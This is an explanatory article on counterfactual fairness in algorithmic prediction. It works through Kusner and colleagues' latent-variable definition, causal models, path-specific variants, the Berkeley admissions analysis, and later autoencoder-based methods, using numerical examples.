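# Counterfactual fairness: the latent-variable method of Kusner and colleagues and its dependence on modelling assumptions

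## What do fairness measures and causal models say?

Counterfactual fairness is a standard for judging a computer model's predictions about people. It counts a prediction as fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different protected group, such as another race or sex. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues proposed the standard in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), when several other standards were already in use. They based it on causal modelling, the part of statistics that deals with cause and effect.

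Suppose a law school wants to admit applicants who will do well in their first year. It knows each applicant's entrance exam score, undergraduate grade average, race and sex. Race and sex are the protected attributes, A, on which the decision must not depend unfairly. The exam score and undergraduate grade average are the features, X. The outcome, Y, is the applicant's average grade at the end of the first year. The school doesn't know Y when the applicant applies, so it trains a model on past students and uses the model's prediction, Ŷ.

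Past students did not all have the same chances. If schooling or prejudice lowered one group's exam scores, a model that learns from those scores will pass the disadvantage on. Researchers disagree about what would make Ŷ fair in such a case.

### Four fairness measures

The simplest approach is *fairness through unawareness*, which a model satisfies if it does not explicitly use the protected attributes A. The Stanford MSE 125 course book *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* calls this the folk theory of fair machine learning and describes it as the easiest rule to check and the hardest to defend.

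It is hard to defend because other features can stand in for A. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call these features redundant encodings. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) point out in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* that a home address often predicts race quite well, and that a person's choice of words may reveal their gender. A model with access to the address can therefore treat races differently even if its data has no "race" column. Lenders did something similar long before machine learning, in a practice called redlining, when they refused service to whole neighbourhoods because the residents were poor or were people of colour.

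Leaving A out can even create a disparity. Kusner and colleagues give the example of a car insurer whose model needs A, here the driver's race, to be fair. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to like red cars. Members of one race also tend to like red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by car colour alone therefore overcharges that race. If it also knows each driver's race, it can subtract the part of the colour preference that goes with race, and what remains is a better guide to aggressive driving.

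A different approach starts from pairs of people. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, require that similar individuals receive similar treatment, a condition now usually called *individual fairness*. Their classifier M assigns each person x a probability for every possible decision, and it must satisfy, for every pair of people x and y,

D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y).

Here d(x, y) measures how much the two people differ in ways that matter for the task, and D is the distance between the two sets of probabilities. If the only decisions are admit and reject, one natural choice of D is the gap between the two chances of admission. If two applicants are 0.1 apart and the first has a 70% chance of getting in, the second's chance must be between 60% and 80%. A school could meet this condition by giving everyone the same chance, so Dwork and colleagues look for the classifier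 that best serves the school's aims among those that meet the condition.

All of this depends on the metric d, and nobody has a general method for finding it. Whoever specifies d has to decide, for example, whether an applicant with a middling score from a poor school is similar to one with the same score from an expensive school or to one with a higher score. Dwork and colleagues call justifying access to the metric "one of the most challenging aspects of our framework". They imagine that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation propose it, and that the public could then debate and refine it. Loftus and colleagues object that this replaces the problem of defining fairness with the problem of defining a fair metric. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) relaxes the requirement to know the full metric, but no method that learns from a sample of distances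 can guarantee the original condition for every pair.

*Demographic parity* drops the comparison of individuals and compares groups. If Ŷ = 1 means that the model recommends admission, and A takes the values 0 and 1 for two groups, the requirement is

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).

The vertical bar means "among those with", so the formula requires equal admission rates. This is attractive because the decision then carries no information about a person's group, which blocks redundant encodings. But it also permits odd decisions. Suppose each group has 100 applicants, of whom 60 in group 0 and 30 in group 1 would do well. A school that picks the 45 most promising applicants from group 0 and 45 applicants at random from group 1 satisfies demographic parity. Hardt and colleagues note that this can happen without malice, when a model was trained on too few members of one group to distinguish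 its strong candidates from its weak ones. They also object that demographic parity rules out a perfect predictor whenever outcome rates differ between groups. In the example, a school that could foresee every result would admit 60 applicants from group 0 and 30 from group 1, which violates demographic parity.

*Equality of opportunity* is their alternative. It compares rates only among people who would in fact do well. Let Y = 1 now stand for a good first year and Y = 0 for a poor one. The requirement is

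P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1).

A school that admits 48 of the 60 strong applicants in group 0 must admit 24 of the 30 in group 1, so that it admits 80% of the strong applicants in each group. A perfect predictor always meets this requirement.

That last property is a strength only if Y is a fair standard. First-year grades may reflect bias, and a model that predicts them perfectly would then reproduce it. Loftus and colleagues raise this objection against equalised odds, a stricter version of the same idea that also compares the groups' error rates among people with Y = 0. If police are unfairly quicker to decide that members of a minority have broken parole, a model can reproduce those decisions and still satisfy equalised odds.

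Anyone can check demographic parity and equality of opportunity from a table of A, Y and Ŷ, without knowing how the values came about. Hardt and colleagues deliberately chose this kind of measure to avoid making assumptions about particular features. They also proved that this choice limits what the measures can distinguish, because two situations in which the variables depend on one another in different ways, and which people might judge differently, can produce exactly the same table.

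Graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973 show why comparing admission rates may not be enough to judge fairness. The university admitted about 44.3% of the men who applied and 34.6% of the women. Yet the rates within each department were roughly equal, and women had applied more often to the departments that rejected most applicants. Whether this was fair depends on why women chose those departments. Loftus and colleagues point out that even the original study attributed these choices to women's "socialisation and education", which is a claim about causes. Making such claims precise requires a notation for expressing them.

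### Causal graphs and structural equations

A causal graph is a diagram in which each variable is a point and an arrow runs from each cause to its direct effect. The arrows never form a loop, so no variable is a cause of itself. Suppose race affects the quality of the school a child attends, and the school affects the later exam score:

race → schooling → exam score.

A variable is a *descendant* of A if A causes it, directly or through other variables. Schooling is a direct effect of race, and the arrows lead from race to the exam score through other variables, so both are descendants of race.

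The graph shows which variables affect which, and *structural equations* specify by how much. Each observed variable has one equation, which gives its value as a function of its direct causes and of unrecorded background factors. These background factors are the *latent variables*, U, and nothing else in the model causes them. For an exam score, they might include talent, effort and how well the applicant slept the night before. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016) observe in their introductory textbook, *Causal Inference in Statistics*, that people usually know the arrows better than the equations. Their example is that most of us are confident that height helps in basketball but would hesitate to say by how much.

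These equations have a direction. An equation such as X = 2A + U describes how X gets its value from A and U. It can be rearranged to put A on the left, but it would then no longer describe how A gets its value. Raising someone's exam score, for example, does not change their race. The latent variables account for all the differences between people, because once their values are fixed, the equations determine every other variable. Pearl and colleagues therefore let each complete setting of the latent variables represent one individual.

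An *intervention* is a change made from outside the system. In the model, it replaces the equation for one variable with a constant, which removes the arrows into that variable on the graph. This differs from observing that the variable has a certain value. In an example from Pearl and colleagues, ice cream sales and crime both rise in hot weather, so days with low sales also tend to have little crime. But if a city closed its ice cream shops, crime would not change, because the closure cuts the link between sales and temperature. Causal modellers write do(X = x) for setting X to x, and X = x for observing that value. The effects of an intervention travel only along the arrows, so an intervention on A can change only A's descendants.

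Researchers can frame such questions using graphs, structural equations or potential outcomes, and many statisticians prefer potential outcomes. *Causal Inference* (2025) compares the three frameworks and finds that they often lead to compatible or complementary insights.

### A counterfactual in three steps

An intervention in this sense is about a population, as when we ask what would happen to exam scores if some variable took a given value for everyone. A *counterfactual* can be about one person we already know something about, as when we ask what this applicant would have scored had she belonged to the other group. No experiment can answer that second question directly, because she cannot sit the same exam on the same day as a member of both groups. A causal model can answer it in three steps.

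Suppose that the equation for the score is

X = 2A + U,

so that belonging to group 1 is worth two points, perhaps because its members went to better schools, and U covers everything else. The applicant has A = 1 and X = 5.

The first step, *abduction*, works out her latent variable U from what is known about her. Since 5 = 2 × 1 + U, her U is 3. The second step, *action*, intervenes on the model by setting A to 0 and leaving the rest unchanged. The third step, *prediction*, runs the equation again with her own U and gives X = 2 × 0 + 3 = 3, so she would have scored 3 if she had belonged to group 0.

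The applicant's counterfactual score differs from the average score of actual members of group 0. If U averages 1 in every group, the average score in group 0 is 1. Her counterfactual score is higher because it is calculated with her own talent and effort unchanged.

The same steps work when several variables depend on one another. Pearl and colleagues describe a student, Joe, in an after-school programme. Time in the programme (X) affects homework (H), and both affect the exam score (Y):

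H = 0.5X + U_H

Y = 0.7X + 0.4H + U_Y

All quantities are in standard deviations from the average. Joe has X = 0.5, H = 1 and Y = 1.5, and the counterfactual is his score if he had done twice the homework. Abduction gives U_Y = 1.5 − 0.35 − 0.4 = 0.75. Action replaces the equation for homework with H = 2. Prediction then gives Y = 0.35 + 0.8 + 0.75 = 1.9. His time in the programme stays at 0.5 because homework does not cause it.

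With real data, the record usually contains too little information to determine U exactly, so abduction means computing a probability distribution for the latent variables from the record. Suppose that in the equation X = 2A + U, U is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4, that the pass mark is 4, and that the school knows only that an applicant from group 1 passed. Her score was 2 + U, so U could be 2, 3 or 4, each with probability one third. In group 0 her score would have been U, and she would have passed only if U was 4, so her chance of passing would have been one in three.

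Each of these answers depends on the assumed equation. If we assume X = 3A + U instead of X = 2A + U, the applicant who scored 5 has U = 2 instead of 3, and her counterfactual score becomes 2, even though her observed data are the same. Pearl (2009), in the survey *Causal inference in statistics*, stresses "the conditional nature of all causal and counterfactual claims". With enough data, one could probably choose between these two equations by comparing group averages, provided that U is unrelated to A. This will not work in general, because infinitely many sets of structural equations can fit the same observations, as Kusner and colleagues acknowledge.

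## When is a classifier counterfactually fair?

Kusner and colleagues state their standard for any predictor Ŷ, whether it sorts people into classes, such as admit and reject, or gives each person a number. They assume a causal model, with its graph, its structural equations and a distribution for the latent variables U. Ŷ is then counterfactually fair if, for every possible record X = x and A = a,

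P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y and every other value a′ that A can take.

Ŷ_{A←a}(U) is the prediction a person gets when we set A to a, run the structural equations from that person's latent variables, and pass the resulting features to the predictor. The left side describes her actual prediction, because a is the group she belongs to. On the right, we set A to a′ and let everything that A causes change with it. The condition after the bar is the same on both sides because we infer U from her real record in each case.

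The applicant from group 1 who scored 5 under the equation X = 2A + U would have scored 3 in group 0. If the school uses her score as its prediction, she gets 5 in reality and 3 in the counterfactual, so the predictor is unfair. If it uses X − 2A, she gets 3 in both cases. The definition compares probabilities because a record often leaves U uncertain. For example, the school might admit everyone who passes and know only that she passed. She is then certain to be admitted in reality, but in group 0 she would have a one in three chance of passing and being admitted.

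The definition does not require predictions to be accurate. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, points out that a coin flip satisfies it. Silva, one of the four researchers who proposed the standard, describes it as a filter on the information that may reach a prediction. A developer can look for the most accurate predictor that the filter allows.

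The easiest way to make Ŷ counterfactually fair is to compute it only from variables that are neither A nor descendants of A. Kusner and colleagues prove that this is sufficient in their Lemma 1. Let W be such a variable, and fix the person's latent variables at some value u. Setting A to a or to a′ changes only A and its descendants, so W has the same value either way. This is true for every u that fits her record, and each u has the same probability on both sides of the definition because both condition on that record. W therefore has the same distribution on both sides, and so does any function of W or of several such variables.

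Kusner and colleagues' lemma states that a classifier is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that are not descendants of the protected attribute A. Latent variables always meet this condition because nothing in the model causes them, so the method infers the latent variable U from each record and predicts from it. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If X = 2A + U, the rule X − 2A uses a descendant of A but is still fair, because subtracting 2A leaves only U.

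### Comparing a person with herself

Kusner and colleagues call counterfactual fairness an individual-level definition. Their example has the structural equation X = A + U and the predictor Ŷ = λU, where λ is a nonzero constant. If two people both have X = 5, the one with A = 1 has U = 4 and gets a prediction of 4λ, while the one with A = 0 has U = 5 and gets 5λ. People with the same X therefore get different predictions depending on their group. But changing either person's A would not change their prediction, because their U would stay the same.

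These results are compatible because they involve different comparisons. If we hold X at 5 and vary A, we are comparing two people, since nobody in this example would score 5 in both groups. The difference of λ is between these two people, whose latent variables differ.

A weaker requirement concerns averages. It sets A to each value for the whole population and compares the results:

P(Ŷ = 1 | do(A = a)) = P(Ŷ = 1 | do(A = a′)).

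Loftus and colleagues acknowledge that this has an advantage, since it needs no assumption about how one person's outcomes in two different worlds are related, which nobody can observe. But it allows a lot of unfairness to cancel out. *Capuchin* (2019), a paper on repairing biased databases, gives the example of a college in which one department admits only qualified men and another only qualified women. Suppose that 100 qualified people apply to each department, and that sex does not affect where they apply. The college would admit 100 people whether all the applicants were men or all were women. The averages match, but every qualified applicant would get the opposite decision if their sex were different. A predictor that is counterfactually fair for every record also has equal averages, since averaging equal probabilities gives equal results, but the college example shows that a predictor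 can have equal averages without being counterfactually fair for every record.

According to *Capuchin*, the definition is fully individual only under certain assumptions. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, call the definition ambiguous. On one reading, the prediction must stay the same for each value of U. On the other, the differences need only average to zero over all the values of U that fit a record, so positive and negative differences can cancel out.

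The difference disappears for most predictors in practical use. If a predictor computes one number from the record and uses no randomness, the person's actual prediction is certain. The counterfactual prediction can then have the same distribution only if it equals that number with probability one, which leaves no room for positive and negative differences to cancel. The two readings do come apart when the predictor itself is random. Imagine a school that tosses a coin for each applicant and admits members of group 1 on heads and members of group 0 on tails. Everyone has a 50% chance in either group, so the definition is satisfied, although on any given toss a change of group would reverse the decision. Kusner and colleagues considered a stricter version that would exclude this,

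P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) | X = x, A = a) = 1,

and decided against it, partly because they found it unclear whether such added randomness is unfair at all. Silva calls the cases in which only the stricter version fails "essentially useless scenarios".

A causal model also provides the measure of similarity that Dwork and colleagues' definition of individual fairness does not specify. Under X = 2A + U, an applicant from group 1 who scored 5 and an applicant from group 0 who scored 3 both have U = 3, so a predictor based on U treats them alike. Loftus and colleagues compare this to matching, a statistical procedure that estimates what would have happened to a person by finding a similar person in the other group.

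Unlike counterfactual fairness, Dwork and colleagues' condition applies to every pair of people and limits how fast predictions can change as people become less similar. A counterfactually fair school could admit everyone with U above 3 and reject an applicant with U = 2.99. Counterfactual fairness also requires a causal model instead of a similarity metric, and both are hard to supply. Plečko and Bareinboim argue that a metric needs causal knowledge anyway. In their example, two companies use an aptitude test in hiring, and the metric compares applicants by test result alone. The company that directly favours one sex satisfies Dwork and colleagues' condition, because an unrecorded factor hides the favouritism, while the company that favours neither sex violates it.

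### The red car and the limits of ordinary regression

The example of the car insurer shows the definition at work on a common statistical method. Let A be 1 for drivers of the race that tends to like red cars and −1 for all other drivers, with equal numbers of each, so that A has variance 1. Let U be aggressiveness, with mean 0 and variance 1, unrelated to A. The preference for red cars, X, and the accident rate, Y, both measured from the average, are

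X = αA + βU

Y = γU.

To keep the numbers simple, set α, β and γ to 1.

An insurer that leaves race out fits a linear regression of Y on X, which means it looks for the multiple of X with the smallest average squared error. That multiple is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X:

βγ Var(U) / (α² Var(A) + β² Var(U)) = 1/2.

So it predicts X/2. A driver with U = 0.5 has X = 1.5 if A = 1 and X = −0.5 if A = −1. The predictions are 0.75 and −0.25, although the driver is equally aggressive in both cases. The predictor satisfies fairness through unawareness but is not counterfactually fair.

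Now let the insurer use both X and A. Rearranging the first equation gives U = (X − αA)/β, so

Y = (γ/β)X − (αγ/β)A.

Y is an exact linear function of X and A, and the regression recovers it. With all the constants at 1, the prediction is X − A. The driver with U = 0.5 gets a prediction of 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 if A = 1 and −0.5 + 1 = 0.5 if A = −1. The formula uses race only to remove its effect on car colour.

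This success depends on A having no effect on Y. Kusner and colleagues also describe a university that wants to predict which students will do well after they graduate. A student's talent, U, and gender, A, both influence their grades, X, and gender also affects later success directly, through discrimination:

Y = γU + ηA.

Substituting for U as before gives

Y = (γ/β)X + (η − αγ/β)A.

This is again an exact linear function of X and A, so the same regression reproduces it. A student with A = a gets the prediction γU + ηa, which changes with a, so the predictor is unfair. If η is also 1, a student with U = 0.5 gets a prediction of 1.5 or −0.5 depending on gender. The coefficient on A is then 1 − 1 = 0, so gender is an input to the regression but has no weight. The predictions are still unfair because gender affects the grades.

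The same thing happens when A affects Y only through X. In another of their examples, a city predicts arrests from the neighbourhoods where people live. Segregation makes neighbourhood depend on race, and heavier policing in some neighbourhoods leads to more arrests there, so Y = γU + θX. Substituting αA + βU for X gives Y = (γ + βθ)U + αθA, and the regression on X and A again reproduces Y, including the part due to race. The supplement to the 2017 paper gives the wrong coefficient on U in both examples because of an algebra mistake, but it correctly concludes that both predictors are unfair.

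In each case the regression on X and A reproduces Y, so its predictions are only as fair as Y. Even a perfect forecast can therefore be counterfactually unfair. Kusner and colleagues imagine a bank that predicts whether applicants will repay a loan. Some prejudiced employers refuse to hire qualified members of one group, and people without jobs default more often. A qualified applicant whom such an employer turned away might have had a job and repaid the loan if they had belonged to the other group. A bank that predicted every default correctly would pass the employers' prejudice on to its own customers, while a predictor based only on applicants' qualifications would avoid this.

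### Causes of the protected attribute

Lemma 1 allows a classifier to use any variable that A does not affect, including the causes of A. Suppose race is the protected attribute and the data include the race of each applicant's mother. The arrow runs from the mother's race to the applicant's race, so the mother's race is not a descendant of A. A school could base its predictions entirely on the mother's race and still meet the definition of counterfactual fairness.

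Kusner and colleagues attribute the problem in this case to the choice of A. They argue that if race is protected, the mother's race should be too, and that the set of protected attributes should typically include all of its members' causes in the graph. They call this *ancestral closure*.

Plečko and Bareinboim read it as a requirement, and object that it is very hard to meet because all the causes of A would have to be known and recorded. Race and home address, for example, may be linked through a long history that no dataset contains. They tested two datasets common in fairness research. Race was statistically related to age and sex in COMPAS, a criminal justice dataset, and sex was related to age and race in Adult, a census dataset. Neither dataset records what might explain these links.

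Silva replied in 2024 that ancestral closure "was never a fundamental property of counterfactual fairness". He explained that the passage came out of a discussion with reviewers and took responsibility for its confusing wording. He had meant it as an example of how a causal graph might lead someone to reconsider which attributes to protect. This answers the charge that the definition is impossible to apply, but it also means that the definition does not prevent the use of the mother's race unless someone notices the problem and adds her race to the list of protected attributes.

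### Fair and unfair routes from A

A similar judgement arises for the variables that A affects. Plečko and Bareinboim give the example of a company that sets salaries. Let A be 1 for men and 0 for women, and let performance W and salary Y follow

W = −A + U_W

Y = A + W + U_Y.

If a company's female employees perform one unit better on average, and the executive who sets salaries unconsciously gives men one unit extra, the two effects cancel and nobody's salary would change with their sex. The salaries are then counterfactually fair, even though the company pays women no more than men for better work.

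Silva objects that the standard is meant for building predictors, not for judging salaries that a company has already set. He says a counterfactually fair predictor of Y would use U_W, and that anyone unhappy with this has chosen to discard the information about sex contained in W. But because U_W = W + A, this predictor gives men one unit more than women with the same performance, which is the feature that troubled Plečko and Bareinboim. In the red car example, the same kind of adjustment was clearly right, because one racial group's preference for red cars had nothing to do with accidents. Here it is right only if the gap in performance is itself the result of unfair treatment, which we cannot determine from the equations.

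*Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification* (2020) likewise argues that an algorithm can be fair without meeting the definition. One remedy is *path-specific fairness*, which removes the influence of A only along the causal routes that someone has judged unfair. Kusner and colleagues included a version in their supplement, with Berkeley's 1973 admissions as the example. There, sex (A) influences the choice of department (D), and the department influences the decision (Ŷ). Sex might also influence the decision directly:

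sex → department → decision

sex → decision.

Suppose one department admits 60% of its applicants and another admits 20%, regardless of sex. A woman applied to the second, but with the same latent variables she would have applied to the first if she had been a man. Her chance of admission is 20% but would have been 60%, so the process violates the original definition. But if we regard the choice of department as her own, neither department has treated her unfairly.

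The path-specific version handles this by holding some features fixed. Let D stand for all the features that lie on no unfair route, and d for their actual values. The requirement becomes

P(Ŷ_{A←a, D←d}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′, D←d}(U) = y | X = x, A = a).

The woman's counterfactual is now a man who applied to the same department and also has a 20% chance. Only a direct effect of sex on the decision would violate the condition, so a predictor may use the department.

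Holding features fixed becomes more complicated when a permitted feature influences one that is not permitted. Loftus and colleagues extend the Berkeley example with funding, F, which depends on both sex and department. If only the choice of department is acceptable, the counterfactual prediction is

Ŷ(a′, F(a′, D(a)), D(a)).

Here the counterfactual changes the applicant's sex from a to a′ in its effects on funding and the decision, but keeps the department she chose with sex a. A fair predictor cannot use her actual funding by itself. It can use her department and the latent variables that affect her funding. It can also use the two amounts she would have received as a man and as a woman in that department, because both stay the same in the counterfactual.

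Whether the route through the department is fair remains a value judgement. Kusner and colleagues accept it on the assumption that applicants choose freely. A year later, they wrote that applicants have some say in where they apply but no control over the society they were born into, including its gender norms and shortage of professional role models. Someone who gives more weight to these influences would treat the route as unfair and return to the original definition.

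Whether the Berkeley data show a violation depends on the version of the definition. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) analyses both. The original definition implies equal overall admission rates here, so the gap between men and women is enough to violate it. If nothing unrecorded affects both the choice of department and the decision, testing the path-specific version means checking whether men and women have equal chances of admission within each department. The original study of Berkeley's 12,763 applicants did not find enough evidence to reject equal chances within departments.

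The assumption about unrecorded causes is questionable, however. The statistician William Kruskal objected in the 1970s that a factor such as an applicant's state of residence might influence both. Bhadane and colleagues add technical skill as another candidate. Once such factors are possible, equal rates within departments no longer show that sex has no direct effect, and a weaker test has to replace the comparison. If sex has no direct effect, then for every department d

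P(D = d, Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) + P(D = d, Ŷ = 0 | A = 0) ≤ 1,

and the same must hold with the two sexes exchanged. The reason is that each applicant is someone whom department d either would or would not admit, whatever their sex. The first term counts only women whom it would admit, and the second only men whom it would reject. If the hidden factors are equally common among men and women, these two shares cannot add up to more than 1.

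Bhadane and colleagues applied the test to the six largest departments, and all the sums were below 0.4. The data are therefore compatible with sex having a direct effect and with it having none, so Bhadane and colleagues conclude that fairness is "undecidable" from these records. They reached the same conclusion for 5,239 doctoral students at a Dutch university, where 6.57% of the men and 3.68% of the women graduated with distinction. The gap remained within academic fields, so an analyst who ruled out hidden common causes would have called the awards unfair.

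## How did Kusner and colleagues build predictors from latent variables?

Any function of the latent variables U is counterfactually fair, but no applicant's record contains U. Kusner and colleagues therefore proposed an algorithm, FairLearning, that infers U from the record and trains a predictor on the result. It needs a causal model and a set of past records, each containing A, X and Y. The algorithm does not check the causal model. Kusner and colleagues treat that as a separate task, for which statisticians already have methods.

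### The steps of FairLearning

Take the earlier pass-or-fail example, in which X = 2A + U, U is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the pass mark is 4. FairLearning begins with abduction. For each student i, it draws m random values of U from the distribution

P(U | x_i, a_i),

where x_i and a_i are the features and group on the student's record. For a student from group 1 who passed, about 100 of every 300 draws will be 2, 100 will be 3 and 100 will be 4. In more complicated models this distribution often has no simple formula. Kusner and colleagues then use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that approximates a distribution by taking a long series of random steps.

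The algorithm next replaces each record with m copies and attaches one of the draws to each copy. All the copies keep the student's real first-year grade, y_i. It then trains a predictor g, which could be a simple regression or a neural network, on this larger dataset. The inputs to g are U and any recorded features W that A does not affect. Training chooses the settings θ of g that minimise the total loss

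Σ_i Σ_j loss(y_i, g_θ(u_ij, w_i)),

where u_ij is the j-th draw for student i and the loss might be the squared error.

For a new applicant with record x\*, a\*, the algorithm infers the distribution of U again and reports the average prediction:

Ỹ = E[g(U, w\*) | x\*, a\*].

If g simply returns U, an applicant from group 1 who passed gets the average of 2, 3 and 4, which is 3.

FairLearning uses the grades Y to train g but not to draw U. The school will not know a new applicant's grade, so drawing U based on grades would train the predictor on information that is unavailable when it is used. A modeller may still use Y beforehand to fit the causal model. Even if the grades reflect prejudice, Lemma 1 applies to g because A affects none of g's inputs.

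### Three levels of assumption

Kusner and colleagues describe three ways to build the predictor's inputs, which they call levels because each assumes more than the one before.

Level 1 uses only recorded features that A does not affect. Someone must decide which features are descendants of A, but this level needs no equations or latent variables. *Counterfactual Fairness with Disentangled Causal Effect Variational Autoencoder* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a woman who went to a women-only school. If she had been a man, her school would have been different but her year of birth would not, so a level 1 predictor could use her year of birth. However, few features pass this test. In the law school data, Kusner and colleagues believed that race and sex affected every available feature, so a level 1 predictor had no features to use.

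At level 2, the modeller adds latent variables by proposing a hidden cause of several features and a probability distribution for each feature given its causes. For the law school data, Kusner and colleagues proposed a single hidden cause, the student's knowledge, which influences undergraduate grades, the entrance exam score and first-year grades. A level 1 predictor has to discard the exam score because race affects it, but at level 2 the modeller can use the score to infer knowledge. This requires assuming that knowledge is a single quantity, that it is independent of race and sex, and that its relationship to each feature has a particular mathematical form. The modeller then estimates the parameters of the equations from the data.

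Level 3 assumes an additive-noise model, in which each feature is a function of its causes plus an error term:

X = f(A) + e.

The modeller fits a regression that predicts X from A and subtracts the prediction from the actual X. This residual is the estimate of e and becomes an input to g. If the average exam score in group 1 is 3, an applicant from that group who scored 5 has a residual of 2. No sampling is needed because the equation allows only one value of e. Level 3 also keeps more information than level 2, since it removes only the part of the score that A explains, while level 2 keeps only what can be inferred about knowledge from the score. In the law school experiment, the level 3 predictor was slightly more accurate than the level 2 one.

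The extra assumption at level 3 is that a change of group would move everyone's score by the same amount. Suppose instead that the true equation is

X = 2A + (1 + A)U,

and that U averages 1. The average score is then 1 in group 0 and 4 in group 1. An applicant with U = 3 would score 3 in group 0 and 8 in group 1, so her residual would be 2 in one group and 4 in the other. A predictor that uses the residual would therefore treat her differently depending on her group. A careful modeller could spot this particular mistake, because the residuals are twice as spread out in group 1.

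### When the reported average depends on the group

At level 3 the record determines e exactly, so the algorithm outputs g(e). At level 2 the record usually leaves U uncertain, so the algorithm outputs an average over U's possible values. That average depends on x and a, which both change in the counterfactual.

The earlier example, X = 2A + U, shows the effect if the pass mark is lowered from 4 to 3 and g returns U. The lowest possible score in group 1 is 3, so everyone in that group passes. Passing therefore gives no information about U in group 1, and all its members get the prediction 2.5. In group 0, people with U = 3 or 4 pass and get 3.5, while people with U = 1 or 2 fail and get 1.5. The average prediction is 2.5 in both groups, but the predictions vary only in group 0. A school that admits everyone with a prediction of at least 3 would admit half of group 0 and nobody from group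 1.

The averages match whenever U is independent of A, because

E[ E[g(U) | X, A] | A = a ] = E[g(U) | A = a] = E[g(U)].

The spread of the predictions can differ between groups. The more the features reveal about U in a group, the more the predictions in that group vary.

Kusner and colleagues acknowledge in their supplement that when the record does not determine U, predictions averaged over U will typically depend on A. They reply that this is a comparison between different people. That reply works for g(U), since each person keeps the same U in the counterfactual, but not for the reported average. An applicant from group 1 gets 2.5, but in group 0 she would get either 3.5 or 1.5, with equal probability. The reported prediction is therefore unfair to her by the original definition, even though g(U) is fair. The problem shrinks as the features determine U more precisely, and it disappears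 when they determine it exactly. Later work still uses such averages. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026), for example, takes each student's average knowledge from the level 2 model.

### Why independence from A is not enough

Machine learning researchers already had a way to extract latent variables that carried little information about A. In *The Variational Fair Autoencoder*, Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015) trained one neural network, the encoder, to turn each record into a latent variable Z, and another, the decoder, to reconstruct the record from Z and A. Because the decoder receives A separately, Z does not need to contain it. Some information about A can still leak into Z, especially when A is correlated with the outcome that Z should help predict. Louizos and colleagues therefore added a penalty, *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which increases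 as the distributions of Z in the two groups move apart.

Kusner and colleagues object that this kind of penalty is "neither necessary nor sufficient for counterfactual fairness". They describe the penalty as matching the latent variables of people with the same X but different A. Louizos and colleagues' formula compares whole groups, averaged over X, but the objection applies to that version too.

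To see why the penalty is not sufficient, suppose U is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4 in both groups. An encoder could set Z = U for group 0 and Z = 5 − U for group 1. Z would have the same distribution in both groups, so the penalty would be zero. The decoder could still reconstruct every record, because it receives A and can reverse the order for group 1. But an applicant with U = 4 would have Z = 4 in group 0 and Z = 1 in group 1, so a predictor based on Z would treat her very differently depending on her group.

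The penalty is not necessary either. If the women in a dataset are younger than the men, year of birth is correlated with sex. But sex does not cause year of birth, so a predictor that uses it is counterfactually fair by Lemma 1. A penalty that forced the groups to match would remove this permitted information.

Kusner and colleagues require the equation for X to describe a real causal mechanism. If it does, the distribution P(U | X, A) is correct and needs no adjustment. They do accept penalizing dependence between the latent variables and a feature's causes when fitting the causal model, because the model explicitly assumes they are independent.

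### Learning the latent variables with neural networks

Researchers soon combined the two approaches by keeping an assumed causal graph but letting autoencoders learn the equations. Grari, Lamprier and Detyniecki (2020), in *Adversarial Learning for Counterfactual Fairness*, explain that the 2017 method required strong assumptions about the distribution of each variable, and that autoencoders could capture more complex, nonlinear relationships. In the usual graph, A and U both affect the features and the outcome, and no arrow connects A and U. The encoder performs abduction, and the decoder then produces a counterfactual record from the same U and a different A.

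Many of these methods use the latent variables only during training. They generate a counterfactual version of each person and penalise the predictor when its predictions for the person and the counterfactual version differ. The finished predictor takes the ordinary features as its input, so there is no need to infer U for every new applicant. However, the penalty does not guarantee equal predictions.

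Pfohl, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction*, used this approach to predict long hospital stays and deaths in hospital from electronic health records. They changed the definition of counterfactual fairness to require equal predictions only when the patient's outcome would be the same in both groups. A patient's sex, for example, might affect the risk of death, and a doctor would want the prediction to reflect that. Pfohl and colleagues describe the method's causal assumptions as untestable, and they offer no formal guarantee that their autoencoder finds the right counterfactuals, even if the assumed graph is correct.

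According to Grari and colleagues, several research groups found the same leak that Louizos and colleagues had described, in which the inferred U still depended on A, and some of them added MMD penalties to reduce the dependence. Grari and colleagues replaced the penalty with an adversary, another neural network that learns to predict A from U while the encoder learns to make that prediction fail. They measured the remaining dependence on a scale from 0 (independent) to 1 (strictly dependent). On the Adult census data, with sex as the protected attribute and an encoder that received only X and Y, the dependence was 0.61 with no constraint, 0.61 and 0.69 with two kinds of MMD penalty, and 0.18 with the adversary.

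Grari and colleagues then trained income predictors with a penalty for counterfactual unfairness. Accuracy on the Adult data fell from 84.2% to between 83% and 84%, whichever way they had inferred U. The fairness scores on real datasets are less informative because nobody knows the true counterfactuals for the people in the census. Grari and colleagues calculated these scores using counterfactuals from their own adversarial model, so a mistake in that model's assumptions would affect the scores as well. They also tested the method on simulated car insurance customers, whose true counterfactuals they knew, and reported that it did well there too.

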